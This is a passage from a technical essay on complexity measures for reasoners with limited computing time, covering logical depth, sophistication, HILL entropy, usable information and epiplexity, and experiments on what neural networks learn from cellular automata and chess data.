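| x2 | 1,100 | 2,000 |
| x1 and x2 together | 2,100 | 3,000 |
| Saving from describing them together | 100 | 1,000 |

For the unlimited reasoner, the records are independent except for the 100 bits that state the search. Those bits are within the error that the theorems about latents allow, so the empty string mediates between the records. The string d also meets the conditions for a natural latent, but only because it is interchangeable with the empty string, as a million zeros copied into both records would be.

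For the limited reasoner, the records share 1,000 bits, so the empty string fails to mediate by 1,000 bits. Stating d and then the two random parts takes 3,000 bits, so d mediates. It is also generative because a shortest quick description of either record can begin with d, and readable because a short program can copy d from either record. So d is a bounded natural latent in both senses of redundancy, and it contains 1,000 bits that the unlimited reasoner's latent does not.

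The right-hand column needs a proof, because a fast program might conceivably print d and the random parts together more cheaply than separately. Symmetry of information can fail under a fixed deadline, but it holds if the separate descriptions get enough extra time. *Depth, Highness and DNR degrees* (2015) credits this version to Li and Vitányi:

K^t(x,y) ≥ K^t'(x) + K^t'(y|x) − O(log K^t'(x,y)),

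where t' is a longer time limit that depends on t. Its proof is the usual count of partners, which here means running every program of up to about 3,000 bits for 2^40 steps. That search takes around 2^3041 steps plus some bookkeeping, well within 2^10,000. Even with that much time, d takes 1,000 bits. The two random parts almost always take about 2,000 more, whatever time is available. Together they therefore take about 3,000 bits under the deadline, and the same argument gives 2,000 for each record alone.

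The result follows from a counting argument alone, so it would hold even if P equalled NP or one-way functions did not exist. By contrast, the examples of latents that disappear or stop being interchangeable relied on the assumption that some function is hard to invert.

The same string also gives an example of a disappearing latent that doesn't need any such assumption. Bennett points out that two shallow objects can be deep relative to each other. Let x1 be a random 1,000-bit string, and let x2 be x1 with its bits flipped wherever d has a 1. With unlimited time, about 100 bits convert x1 into x2, so x1 is a natural latent that holds nearly everything in both strings. Under the deadline, any quick description of the pair would also yield d by comparing the strings, so the pair must take about 2,000 bits, the same as two unrelated strings, and the empty string mediates.

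These examples require a source that has already run for an astronomical number of steps, and no physical process could take 2^11,000 steps. A more ordinary candidate for a deep string is a block of 300 digits of pi starting at the 10^30th place. If the same block appeared in two documents, a reader with a laptop would conclude that the documents had a common source, while a reader with unlimited computation would recognise that the block follows from the definition of pi. All known methods take far more than 2^40 steps to reach those digits, but nobody has proved that no faster method exists, and the proof covers only strings constructed to be deep.

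Limited reasoners also won't necessarily agree on a new latent when one appears. As in example A, one of them could use the string that a one-way permutation maps to d, and that string is infeasible to compute from d.

### The structure function and emergent levels

The string d is deep, but its short description contains very little. Kolmogorov proposed a different way to measure how much structure an object has. Take a model of x to be a finite set S of strings that includes x. A two-part description of x then takes K(S) bits for the set and log2|S| bits for the position of x within it. The sophistication of x is the smallest K(S) for which

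K(S) + log2|S| ≤ K(x) + c,

where c is a small allowance. It is the length of the simplest model that gives a nearly shortest description.

For each number of bits α, the Kolmogorov structure function gives the smallest log2|S| among models S of x with K(S) ≤ α. Adding some bits of x's position in S to a model always shrinks the set, so the function falls by roughly one bit for each extra bit of model, and faster when the extra bits express a real regularity. It can't fall below K(x) − α, and the sophistication is roughly the value of α where it first reaches that line.

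For the 10,000 flips of a biased coin, the function drops sharply once the model has enough bits to specify the number of heads. If the flips have no other pattern, the function reaches the line at that point.

Bédard and Bergeron (2022), in *An Algorithmic Approach to Emergence*, propose that each sharp drop marks a level of description, and that data with several such drops show emergence. They call the models at these drops "minimal partial models" because each captures some of the regularities, while the position of x in the set encodes the rest. Almost any pattern of drops occurs in some string.

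Bédard and Bergeron's toy example is a gas of particles that move on a grid and pass through one another. A model can state the laws of motion, the size of the grid, the number of particles and the number of time steps, but leave the starting positions unexplained. Because a pseudorandom generator chose those positions, they expect another drop at a more complex model that includes the generator.

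They explicitly leave aside time complexity, but it affects which levels an observer can find. They prove that each partial model can be recovered from x with a hint of about log n bits, but their method runs all programs of the right length until one produces the model. Bob could see that the particles obey the laws of motion, but to detect the generator he would have to search through its seeds, so his account would be missing the level that contains it.

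### Sophisticated strings are extremely deep

Ay and colleagues study effective complexity, which is nearly the same quantity as sophistication but uses probability distributions as models. They prove that, under a mild technical condition on the string, any string of length n with effective complexity above about log n bits must have astronomically large logical depth.

Every nearly shortest program for a highly sophisticated string takes more than f(m) steps, where m is the program's length in bits and f is a simple but very fast-growing function, such as a tower of m exponents. To see why, suppose that a nearly shortest program of m bits prints x within f(m) steps. Let S be the set of all strings that programs of up to m bits print within f(m) steps. Describing S takes few bits, because a program needs only m and f to list every member of S and halt. S has fewer than 2^(m+1) members, so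 specifying x within it takes at most about m bits. S is therefore a simple model that gives a nearly shortest description of x, which means that x has low sophistication.

The converse is false. Computing the string d from its short description takes around 2^11,000 steps, yet d's sophistication is at most about 100 bits, because the set containing only d is a model of that length.

The two measures do agree if one rescales time by the busy beaver function, BB(k), the longest time that any program of up to k bits can run before halting. It eventually exceeds every computable function. On this scale, a running time has the value k if the shortest program that runs at least that long before halting has k bits. The 2^11,000 steps needed to find d have a value of perhaps a few dozen, because a short program can count that high. Antunes and Fortnow proved that a version of sophistication equals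 a version of depth on this scale, up to a logarithmic term, and *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (2013) proves a similar match across significance levels.

Bédard (2020), in *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication*, shows that symmetry of information also holds again at this scale, to within a logarithmic term, when the deadlines are busy beaver numbers. An exhaustive search increases the running time exponentially but adds only a constant on the rescaled clock.

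Every nearly shortest program for a string with, say, 500 bits of sophistication therefore takes at least roughly BB(500) steps to finish. Limited reasoners will never compute such strings from their shortest descriptions, and ordinary physical processes are very unlikely to produce them.

### Cream in coffee

Cream poured into coffee looks simple at first, then develops tendrils, and finally becomes a uniform brown. Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014), in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, tried to measure this rise and fall. Their model starts with cream in the top half of a square grid and coffee in the bottom half. At each step, one randomly chosen pair of neighbouring cream and coffee particles swaps places.

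Sophistication remains low throughout. For any state x, let S be the set of all states that the process reaches after the same number of steps with about the same probability as x. Describing S requires only the rule, the grid size, the number of steps and the probability, which takes about log n bits. A typical x is an ordinary member of S, so the tendrils count as random detail. The same argument applies to any short random program, so sophistication can't distinguish half-mixed coffee from fully mixed coffee.

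But listing S means calculating the probability of every arrangement, and a 100-by-100 grid has about 2^9,993 of them. An observer who can't do this could list every swap instead, but once there have been more swaps than cells, writing out the grid is shorter. Aaronson and colleagues note that the argument for low sophistication fails when both the program for S and the program that finds x within S have limited resources.

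They knew no efficient way to estimate sophistication even with such limits, so they used a cruder measure called apparent complexity. They replaced each cell with the average of a small square around it, labelled each average as mostly coffee, mostly cream or mixed, and measured the size of the resulting image after compressing it with gzip. This size rose and then fell, while the compressed size of the original grid kept rising. Peak apparent complexity grew in proportion to the grid's side length, and maximum entropy grew in proportion to the number of cells.

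A comparison model, in which cream particles move independently and can share a cell, at first showed a similar peak, mainly because random fluctuations pushed borderline cells back and forth between two categories. When the researchers used seven categories and adjusted borderline cells to match their row, that peak flattened, but the one in the original model remained. They also proved that the blurred image is always simple when the particles are independent, because the expected amount of cream depends only on height and time. They have not proved that the interacting model becomes complex, and file compression cannot prove it because it gives only an upper bound on the length of the shortest description.

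The result also depends on the choice of blur. Aaronson and colleagues defend averaging over neighbouring cells by arguing that particles interact only with their neighbours and that observers see large features more easily than small ones. Epiplexity avoids a hand-picked blur by using the best model that runs within a time limit.

Logical depth might also be low for the tendrils. Aaronson and colleagues object that a short, fast program can produce a visually complex pattern, so a long running time is not necessary for complexity.

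### The choice of machine and significance level

Depth also depends on the choice of universal computer and significance level, both of which seem arbitrary. In *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs*, Antunes, Souto and Vitányi (2013) construct a sequence of strings whose depth, at one significance level, grows faster than any computable function of the string's place in the sequence. Raising the level by a single bit makes the depth a computable function of that place.

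Switching between suitable universal computers changes program lengths by at most a constant and multiplies running times by at most a logarithmic factor. Even that small change in length can move one of these strings across its threshold, so a single figure for depth may depend as much on the chosen computer and significance level as on the string.

One remedy, which Bédard uses, is to give the whole trade-off between program length and running time instead of the depth at one level. Changing the computer then shifts the curve only slightly, even where it is steep. Sophistication is similarly sensitive to the allowance c. "Coarse" sophistication minimises the sum of c and the sophistication at c, so a small change in the allowance can't lower the result much.

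The string d is deep by a wide margin. Its shortest program has about 100 bits, and every program that prints it within 2^10,000 steps has at least 1,000, so its depth exceeds 2^10,000 at every significance level below about 900 bits. Suppose translating programs between this computer and another takes 200 bits in either direction. On the other computer, d has a program of at most 300 bits, and its fast programs have at least 800. A different string may be the first that no short program prints within the time limit there, but d is still deep at every level below about 500 bits.

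## Structure and noise for an observer with limited time

Time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, K^t, is small for a pseudorandom generator's output, even though an observer with limited time can't predict that output without the seed. To capture this observer's situation, a measure has to average over everything a source might emit and count only what the observer can do in the time available. Researchers have proposed several such measures, which differ in whether the observer has to recognise a pattern, predict with it, or produce new examples of it.

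### Entropy up to a quick test

HILL entropy, the oldest of these measures, comes from cryptography and is named after Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby. It builds on min-entropy, which is k bits if the most likely outcome has probability 2^-k. A source has at least k bits of HILL entropy if no quick test can distinguish it from some source with k bits of min-entropy. If a pseudorandom generator stretches a 256-bit seed into a million bits, its output has at most 256 bits of min-entropy but about a million bits of HILL entropy.

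With Shannon entropy, a one-bit hint can never remove more than one bit of uncertainty. This weak form of the chain rule also holds for HILL entropy when the observer has no other data, although the guarantee then covers only smaller tests. *A Counterexample to the Chain Rule for Conditional HILL Entropy* (Krenn, Pietrzak and colleagues, 2014) shows that the rule can fail when the observer already has some data Z.

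Their example uses digital envelopes that each hold one bit. An observer with limited time cannot discover the bit without the envelope's opening code, and no code can make the envelope show the other bit. Someone seals a secret bit A in 200 envelopes and the opposite bit in 100 more, then shuffles them. Z is the 300 sealed envelopes, and X is the set of opening codes for the 100 envelopes that hold the opposite bit.

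An observer who has only Z can't distinguish X from the codes for 100 envelopes picked at random from the majority, because the unopened envelopes reveal nothing. There are more than 2^100 ways to pick those envelopes, so X has at least 100 bits of HILL entropy given Z. If the observer also learns A, a quick test can check that all 100 codes open envelopes containing the opposite bit. Only X passes, so its HILL entropy falls to at most one bit. With more envelopes, a one-bit hint can remove arbitrarily many bits of HILL entropy. The construction needs one-way functions that never give two inputs the same output.

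The hint lets the observer recognise X but not find it. Krenn and colleagues note that the chain rule does hold for unpredictability entropy, which depends on the chance that an observer with limited time guesses X.

Recognition also matters in example C, where a match f(s1) = g(s2) is quick to check but infeasible to find. The pair's K^t is about 1,920 bits, but its HILL entropy is only about 1,000 bits, because any source that passes the check must put nearly all its probability on the 2^1000 matching pairs.

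### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure prediction instead. They start from a predictive family V, the set of prediction rules available to an observer. A rule f takes side information x and returns a probability for each possible y. The V-entropy H_V(Y|X) is the smallest average of log2(1/f[x](y)) that any rule in V achieves, and the V-information from X to Y is the reduction that X makes possible:

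I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

The family V must let the observer ignore x, so V-information is never negative. If V contains every possible rule, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information. If V contains only linear rules with a fixed Gaussian error, V-information is proportional to the variance that a linear regression explains.

Processing X can't increase its Shannon information about Y, but it can increase its V-information about Y. Suppose Y is whether tomorrow will be warmer than today, and V contains the prediction rules that Bob's laptop can run. The encrypted broadcast gives him almost no V-information about Y. If someone decrypts it for him, he can use it to predict Y, even though decryption adds no Shannon information.

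V-information also depends on direction. Xu and colleagues point out that if h is a one-way function, x gives a quick observer far more information about h(x) than h(x) gives about x. This claim depends on which prediction rules count as quick. Suppose h is a permutation. Given h(x), a rule could assign probability 1 to the string that h maps to that value and 0 to all others. This rule predicts x perfectly, and evaluating it on any candidate takes one computation of h, but a quick observer couldn't use it to find x. The asymmetry holds only if V excludes such rules, for example by requiring that one can also sample from the predictions quickly.

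For simple predictive families, the error in estimating V-information from a sample typically shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size. *Ordered V-information Growth* reports that these estimates tend to be too high, even for shallow neural networks. It proposes subtracting the estimate obtained for independent variables, but the corrected estimate may be too low for more complex families.

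### The best model that runs in time

Both measures describe only what remains unpredictable. Finzi and colleagues wanted to measure the structure as well, so they applied the two-part description to models with a time limit.

Their time-bounded probabilistic model is a program P that can do two things within T(n) steps. Given any n-bit string x, it returns the probability P(x). Given random bits, it outputs a sample, and it must produce each x with exactly the probability P(x). For a source X, let P* be the model that minimises

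|P| + E[log2(1/P(X))],

where |P| is the program's length and E is the average over the source. If several models tie, P* is the shortest. The epiplexity S_T(X) is the length of P*, and the time-bounded entropy H_T(X) is the average number of bits needed to encode X with it.

A few inequalities follow directly:

- H(X) ≤ S_T(X) + H_T(X) ≤ n + c, for a constant c. No code beats Shannon entropy on average, and a short program that treats every string as equally likely is always available.
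- The sum never increases when the observer gets more time, because every model that was fast enough before still is. Either part alone may rise or fall.

The paper also states that if a bijection f is quick to compute, modelling f⁻¹(X) takes at most |f| + c more bits than modelling X, given time to run f. A model can evaluate a string z by first computing f(z), but to generate a sample it has to run f backwards, so the inequality is reliable only if f is quick in both directions.

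A sequence of n coin flips has an epiplexity of a few bits and a time-bounded entropy of about n bits. A source that emits either 010101… or 101010… has little of either. The table compares the measures, in bits, on three sources. The deadline for example C is still 2^40 steps.

| Source | Shannon entropy | Typical K^t | HILL entropy | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
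| A million coin flips | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | small |
| A million generated bits, 256-bit seed | 256 | a few thousand at most | about 1,000,000 | about 1,000,000 | small |
| The pair (s1, s2) in example C | 1,000 | about 1,920 | about 1,000 | at least about 1,920 | small |

In example C, a fast program could compute the correct probabilities, which are 2^-1000 for every matching pair and 0 for everything else. Time-bounded entropy is still high because no fast program could generate a matching pair.

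Finzi and colleagues show why the simpler approach of replacing K with K^t in the definition of sophistication fails. In the definition they use, the model is a program that must halt on every input, and the rest of the description is its input. An interpreter that runs any program for t steps and then stops always halts. It can therefore serve as the model for every string, with all the content in its input, so every string has about the same small sophistication. A probabilistic model can't easily do this, because to give the probability of x it would have to add up the contributions of all the programs that print x.

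### Why generated bits count as noise

The result for pseudorandom generators has a short proof. A quick model P saves at least t bits on an n-bit string if it gives that string a probability of at least 2^-(n−t). At most 2^(n−t) strings can have a probability that high, so a uniformly random string is one of them with probability at most 2^-t. Checking whether P(x) reaches this threshold is a quick test, so the generator's output passes it with probability at most 2^-t + ε, where ε is the largest advantage any quick test has in telling the output from random strings. For a saving of 20 bits, this bound is about one in a million, plus ε.

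Summing these chances over all t shows that P saves at most about 1 + nε bits on average, so the time-bounded entropy is nearly n bits. The whole description takes at most n + c bits, so the model takes up at most a constant plus about nε bits.

A deterministic program can therefore create time-bounded entropy, although it can't increase Shannon entropy. The 256-bit seed has about 256 bits of time-bounded entropy, and the million-bit output has nearly a million.

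### Two orders of prediction

One-way permutations create an asymmetry in prediction as well as in description length. Let X be a random n-bit string and Y = f(X), where f is a one-way permutation. Predicting X and then Y takes about n bits. For every constant c, predicting Y and then X takes over c log n bits more than that once n is large enough.

To prove this, Finzi and colleagues turn the best quick model of X given Y into an attack on f. The attacker draws one sample from the model given a value y. If the sample is the right x with average probability q, the model's average code length is at least log2(1/q) bits. Since f is one-way, q is smaller than n^-c, which gives the bound. The proof relies on the requirement that models can generate samples. For the idealised permutations of 1,000-bit strings used earlier, with a deadline of 2^40 steps, the extra code length is about 960 bits.

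This has a consequence for Bayes' rule, which requires P(x) times P(y|x) to equal P(y) times P(x|y). Suppose a quick model uses at most ε excess bits for x and at most ε for f(x) given x, which is the easy direction. In the other direction, it needs at least n bits for f(x) and more than c log n for x given f(x). The average gap between the two totals therefore exceeds c log n − 2ε, so for at least one x, the two products differ by a factor of more than n^c/2^(2ε).

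If x is a latent and f(x) is what the reasoner observes, the easy direction is generating observations from the latent, and the hard direction is inferring the latent from them. A reasoner with limited time can have a perfect model of how the latent produces the data and still be unable to draw the conclusions that Bayes' rule requires.

### A secret key as structure

Generated bits have almost no epiplexity, but Finzi and colleagues prove that, if one-way functions exist, the epiplexity of some sources grows at least in proportion to log n.

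The construction uses a pseudorandom function F_K, a fast function with an m-bit key K. Without the key, no fast test can distinguish it from a truly random function. The source keeps K fixed, picks a random m-bit string x for each draw, and outputs x and F_K(x), which is more than four times as long as x. A model that contains the key needs about 2m bits in all, m for K and m for x. A model that treats the whole output as coin flips needs more than 5m bits.

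Any program that does as well as the model with the key must assign high probability to the outputs of F_K. One could use such a program to distinguish F_K from a random function, so any given program can succeed for only a negligible share of keys. There are fewer than 2m programs of up to log m bits, and together they still succeed for only a negligible share of keys. So for some key, the best model is longer than log m bits.

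A logarithmic bound guarantees very little structure. For n equal to a million, it is about 20 bits, ignoring constants, while trained networks store many megabytes. The bound is weak because the proof relies only on an attacker's advantage being negligible. If the advantage were below 2^(-δm) for some fixed δ > 0, the same counting argument would give a bound proportional to n.

The example also shows a problem with reading epiplexity as the structure that a limited observer can extract. The only good model in the proof contains the key, and no quick observer could find the key from the outputs. The definition limits how long a model takes to run, but not how long it takes to find. Finzi and colleagues criticise V-entropy for the same omission. Their practical estimates do count training time, but the formal definition leaves out the search for P*, which is finite for a fixed n and a known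 source but far too slow to be practical.

The encrypted weather broadcast has the same problem. If its key is a fixed part of the source, P* contains the cipher, the key and the daily cycle, and runs easily on Bob's laptop. As measured by epiplexity, Bob then has Alice's world model. If the key is instead one of the random outcomes, Bob's best model is roughly a fair coin. Only the second choice matches what he can learn, but the definition doesn't require it.

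### When less time calls for a longer model

In the Game of Life, a simple rule updates a grid of cells, each either on or off. Small patterns called gliders travel across the grid, while other patterns stay still, blink or emit gliders. An observer with enough time can predict the grid after k steps by applying the rule k times. With less time, an observer can still do better than guessing by recognising the patterns and knowing how they move and collide, but this takes a longer program than applying the rule does.

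Finzi and colleagues turn this into a definition of emergence. Let Φ be the rule for one step, and compare an observer with time T1 to one with a much larger time T2. The system is epiplexity-emergent if, as the grid grows:

- for one step, the two observers' epiplexities differ by no more than a constant;
- for k steps, where k may depend on the size of the grid, the epiplexity of the observer with less time exceeds the other's by an amount that grows without limit.

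Both observers know the starting state, so the difference concerns only how to predict what follows.

With enormous computing power, a short program could play perfect chess by searching every line of play, whereas the program AlphaZero uses a network with millions of parameters. *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)*, a blog post on the paper, gives the example of all theorems that a proof checker accepts. A few lines of code could generate them by trying every possible text, but an observer with limited time would probably need a longer model that stores reusable pieces of mathematics.

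Epiplexity can therefore rise as more computing power lets an observer use more patterns, then fall once the observer has enough power for direct simulation.

Nobody has proved that the Game of Life satisfies the definition. Finzi and colleagues expect a proof to be difficult, because small changes to the rule can destroy the patterns. Their evidence that emergent systems exist comes from training networks on a simpler automaton. Even a proof would not show whether two observers with the same limit need the same catalogue of patterns, because the definition compares only the lengths of their models.

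### Learned models as simple distributions

*How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* (Fortnow, 2026) reaches a similar account of noise from a different starting point. Fortnow treats a trained network as a distribution whose next-bit probabilities are quick to compute from the bits so far. The program that computes them may depend on the input length, which is how he represents the trained weights. He also assumes that every string of length n has a probability of at least 2^(-n^k), for some constant k, because networks never rule out any output.

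Fortnow's condition excludes some models that Finzi and colleagues allow. One example is a model of the pair (f(x), x), written in that order, where f is a one-way permutation. The model can sample a pair quickly by choosing x first, and evaluate a pair quickly by checking that the two parts match, so it meets their definition. But a model that writes one bit at a time would have to produce x after f(x), which means inverting f. Fortnow's condition is closer to how a language model predicts the next token without extra reasoning steps.

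His main theorem is that if any such model μ predicts a pseudorandom generator's output at least as well as the coin-flip model does, then μ must be almost identical to the coin-flip model. Let g(x) be the number of extra bits that μ needs for x, compared with the n bits of the coin-flip model. On the generator's outputs, the average of g is at most zero by assumption. Since g is quick to compute and never extremely large, its average on truly random strings must be nearly the same, or g could be used to tell the generator's outputs from random strings. The average on random strings is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of μ from the uniform distribution, a measure of their difference that is never negative, so it must be close to zero.

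The epiplexity theorem bounds how many bits a time-limited model can save. Fortnow's theorem determines what the model's predictions must be, so any two time-limited models that do at least as well as coin flips must agree almost exactly. This agreement is about noise and doesn't extend to structured sources or to the latents that the two models use.

Fortnow also points out that a good model may exist even if no efficient learner can find it. His example is again a pair (f(x), x), where f is now a cipher with a fixed key. A model that contains the key can decrypt f(x) and predict x quickly, but learning that model from examples would break the cipher.

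### What the number leaves out

Epiplexity gives the length of the best model, but two nearly optimal models can contain very different things. The 10,000 flips of a biased coin are a small example. One model includes the bias, and encoding the flips with it takes about 4,697 bits in total. Another predicts each flip from the tally so far, giving heads a probability of (heads + 1)/(flips + 2). This also takes about 4,697 bits, not counting the few lines of code that either model needs. The second model doesn't contain the bias, so its early predictions are worse, which adds bits to the encoding of the flips.

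The difference can be much larger. In the last section, two records began with the same 1,000-bit string d, which a limited observer can't compute from its short description. One model of the records stores d and needs 2,000 bits for their random parts. Another encodes only the fact that both records begin with the same 1,000 bits, and needs 3,000 bits for the data. The totals differ by a few bits, and which is smaller can depend on the choice of programming language. The epiplexity is therefore either about 1,000 bits or close to zero, even though d is a bounded natural latent either way.

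The same move works for any fixed string that a quick program can read exactly from the data, provided that the model would work equally well with other strings in its place. Such a string may count as either structure or noise. The move doesn't work for the key of the pseudorandom function. A model could generate data by drawing a fresh key, but to evaluate a given output it would have to add up the probabilities over all 2^m keys. That would take too long, so the key has to be in the model.

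Even models of the same length may contain different latents. In example A, one model draws s at random and computes the code f(s), and another draws the code directly. Both are short and encode the data equally well, but only the first contains s.

Later work has tried to make the measure depend on what the observer wants to predict. In *Financial Epiplexity*, Noguer i Alonso (2026) counts only the bits that a model saves over a benchmark on a chosen target, such as next month's return, minus the bits needed to describe the model. The result depends on the investor's computing budget and on how the investor represents the data. This measure separates useful structure from the rest, but it gives only an amount and doesn't identify the latents.

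Zhang and Levin (2026) proposed a substitute for epiplexity because it is easy to optimise during training. A fixed random network processes the data, and a linear readout predicts the trained model's internal representation from its output. The score depends only on the readout's singular values, which describe how strongly it acts in different directions. *Compositional Objectives* (Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian, September 2026) proves that two representations can have identical scores even though a linear classifier can label every input correctly using one and does no better than chance using the other. The proof covers only the substitute, but Finzi and colleagues similarly say that epiplexity itself measures the amount of structure whether or not that structure is relevant to a given task.

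V-information can also be used to compare latents directly. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) defines two representations as functionally similar for a task if neither gives an observer in V any usable information about the task beyond what the other gives. Two representations may differ for an observer limited to simple rules but be equivalent for one with a richer family of rules. In example A, s and f(s) are equally useful to Bob for recognising another document with the same code. They differ for predicting the first half of s, which he can read from s but can't compute from f(s).

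## What networks learn from data whose generator is known

When researchers write the program that generates the data, they know which variables it uses and can check whether a trained network learns the same ones. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on data from several such programs. They mostly measured the length of each learned model rather than examining what it contained, so their results are only indirect evidence about which variables the networks learned. Other researchers have looked inside networks trained on similar data.

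### Estimating the length of a learned model

Epiplexity is the length of the best time-limited model. Nobody can search all programs to find that model, so Finzi and colleagues search only among trained neural networks. They measure a network's length by the bits needed to describe its training run. Counting the bits in its weights would exaggerate the length, since a billion-parameter network that has seen a few examples has learned very little.

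The simpler method is prequential coding. A sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks. For each batch of data, the sender encodes the batch using the network's predictions, and then both train on it. Each batch takes as many bits as the network's loss on it, so the length of the whole message equals the area under the loss curve. The receiver can rebuild both the data and the trained network from this message.

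Finzi and colleagues estimate the length of the network alone by subtracting the bits that the data would take under the final network. This leaves the area between the loss curve and its final level. If the loss falls steadily from 3 bits per token to 2 over the first million tokens and then stays there, the estimate is 500,000 bits. For coin flips, the loss never falls, so the estimate is zero.

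The subtraction relies on symmetry of information to estimate the model's length as K(data, model) − K(data|model). This isn't rigorous, because both measured lengths are only upper bounds, and the difference between two upper bounds need not bound anything. The chain rule can also fail under a time limit, so a program of the estimated length may exist but take far longer to run than training did.

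*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) avoids the subtraction by using two networks, a teacher and a student. The teacher trains on the real data. The student generates candidate batches using random numbers that the receiver can reproduce. The sender picks one so that the chosen batches follow the teacher's distribution, and the student trains on it. The sender transmits only that batch's position in the list of candidates, which takes about as many bits as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between teacher and student.

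Suppose the teacher assigns heads a probability of 0.9, while the student still assigns it 0.5. Sending 1,000 particular flips would take 1,000 bits under the student's predictions. Sending the position of a suitable batch takes about 531 bits, plus at most 23 bits of overhead. Once the student's predictions match the teacher's, each further batch takes only a few bits, however random the data are.

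This method produces an actual program for the student, with a known running time. Finding that program could take around 2^531 proposals in this example, but one can measure its length without the search by drawing each batch directly from the teacher. Qiu and colleagues estimate that this takes about 2.33 times as much compute as ordinary training. Finzi and colleagues report that the method is 2 to 10 times slower in practice, because drawing long sequences from the teacher takes time. The loss-curve estimate is usually several times larger than the length measured this way, but the two methods tend to rank similar datasets in the same order.

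### Three rules of the same length

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update at once. A cell's new value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. There are eight possible patterns of three cells, so eight bits specify a rule, and there are 256 rules.

Finzi and colleagues trained transformers to predict a row of 64 cells from the same row 48 steps earlier. They estimated both quantities for 100 million tokens of output. In the table, XOR gives 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1, and OR gives 1 if at least one is.

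| Rule | New value of a cell | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | the opposite of its left neighbour | low | low |
| 30 | left XOR (centre OR right) | maximal | almost none |
| 54 | centre XOR (left OR right) | medium | high |

Under rule 15, 48 steps only shift the whole row by 48 places, and the networks quickly learned this. Their loss did not improve under rule 30, but it kept falling slowly during training under rule 54. These two rules differ only in that the left and centre cells swap roles, so the length of the generator does not predict how much a network will learn from its output.

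These figures apply to transformers that must give the final row at once, not to every observer with the same computing budget. Applying a rule 48 times to 64 cells takes 3,072 cell updates, or about five billion for the whole dataset, a tiny fraction of the computation the larger networks used. A short program could therefore have predicted the final row perfectly for all three rules within the time limit. By the formal definition, rule 54 would then have very little epiplexity and rule 30 almost no time-bounded entropy.

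### The same data in two orders

With fewer steps, rule 30 becomes learnable in one direction. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on pairs of rows eight steps apart. When the earlier row came first, the loss fell to the Shannon entropy, the lowest value possible. When the later row came first, the loss stayed above that value for every row size they report, although the pairs contain the same information in either order.

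This is the asymmetry that the theorem about one-way permutations predicts when the earlier row is the latent and the later row is the observation. The experiment is weaker evidence than the theorem, because nobody has proved that rule 30 is hard to reverse, and a different network might do better.

Finzi and colleagues made a similar comparison with chess games from the website Lichess, writing each game with the final board either after the moves or before them. Working out the board from the moves is mechanical, but predicting the moves from the final board requires guessing how the game reached that position. The board-first games were harder to predict and had higher epiplexity for networks of up to 160 million parameters trained on about five billion tokens. The difference disappeared when little compute was used.

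Finzi and colleagues then further trained 10-million-parameter networks of each kind on two new tasks, using 50,000 examples per task. The two kinds did about equally well on chess puzzles, but the board-first network was clearly more accurate at judging which side was ahead and by how much. Finzi and colleagues suggest that it had developed a richer representation of the board.

That is plausible, but they did not look for such a representation. A simpler possibility is that the board-first network did better on the evaluation task because it had practised using boards as input, whereas the other network had only had to write them at the end. The evaluation examples start with a board in the same notation as the board-first games, while the puzzles are sequences of moves.

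### Inferring what the generator was given

A generator can choose a hidden value first and compute the data from it. A network that predicts the data has to infer that value, or something equally useful, and this may require a procedure that the generator doesn't contain.

Finzi and colleagues tested this with four steps of rule 30 on 32 cells. They hid the first h cells of the starting row, for h from 0 to 5, and trained a network to predict the final row. The loss settled at h bits, the lowest possible value, but the training compute needed to reach it grew exponentially with h. Estimated epiplexity also rose with h. These results would fit a network that runs rule 30 forward from all 2^h possible starting rows and discards those that disagree with the cells seen so far.

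The low loss shows that the network must carry some information about the hidden bits, because the later cells are predictable only by using the earlier ones to narrow those bits down. That information could take the form of the bits themselves, a list of the candidates not yet ruled out or some other encoding, and we can't tell which from the loss alone.

In an easier case, the source is a Markov chain with eight symbols, so the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. A table lists these probabilities, with one row for each current symbol. The network receives the table with h rows missing, followed by a sequence of 512 symbols. It can look up the rows it has, but must estimate the missing ones from the transitions it has seen so far.

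The networks' final loss matched the best achievable by using the given rows of the table and estimating the missing ones. The loss curve suggests that they learned to use the given rows before they learned to estimate the missing ones. Epiplexity was higher when some rows were missing than when all or none were, which makes sense if only the mixed case requires both procedures. The generator has the whole table, so it never estimates anything.

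Kazemian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Induction Heads*, looked inside networks that had to make a similar inference. They trained two-layer transformers on cellular automata in which every sequence follows a new, undisclosed rule, often a random one. The best possible prediction comes from counting. If a neighbourhood c has occurred n times and the value y followed k times, the probability of y is

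(k + α)/(n + Vα),

where V is the number of possible values and α describes how the rules were chosen. With two values and α = 1, a neighbourhood that led to a 1 in seven cases out of nine gives a probability of 8/11.

The trained networks came within 0.005 nats (about 0.007 bits) of this ideal. Their first layer collects the cells of the relevant neighbourhood, which are far apart when the grid is flattened into a single line of tokens. The second layer attends to earlier cells with the same neighbourhood and averages what followed them. The attention patterns fit this account, and so do probes, which test what can be read from a layer's activity. The generator's latent is a rule, but these networks predict from earlier examples and don't need a separate variable that represents the rule. Similarly, the coin model that predicts from a running tally doesn't need a separate variable for the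 coin's bias.

A network can also make nearly perfect predictions without having recovered the rule. In *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?*, Guo and Liu (2026) gave networks eight frames of an 8-by-8 grid governed by an unfamiliar rule and asked them to predict the next eight. A standard convolutional network got 96.3% of cells right but only 18.9% of continuations entirely right, and five times as much training did not help. A transformer with 6.6 million parameters got 52.7% of continuations entirely right.

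The networks had all the information they needed. When Guo and Liu changed the convolutional network to process pairs of adjacent frames together, linking each situation to its outcome, it completed 99.7% with only 18,000 parameters. So a short, fast model existed, but standard training of the usual architectures did not reliably find it.

### Simulation or a list of patterns

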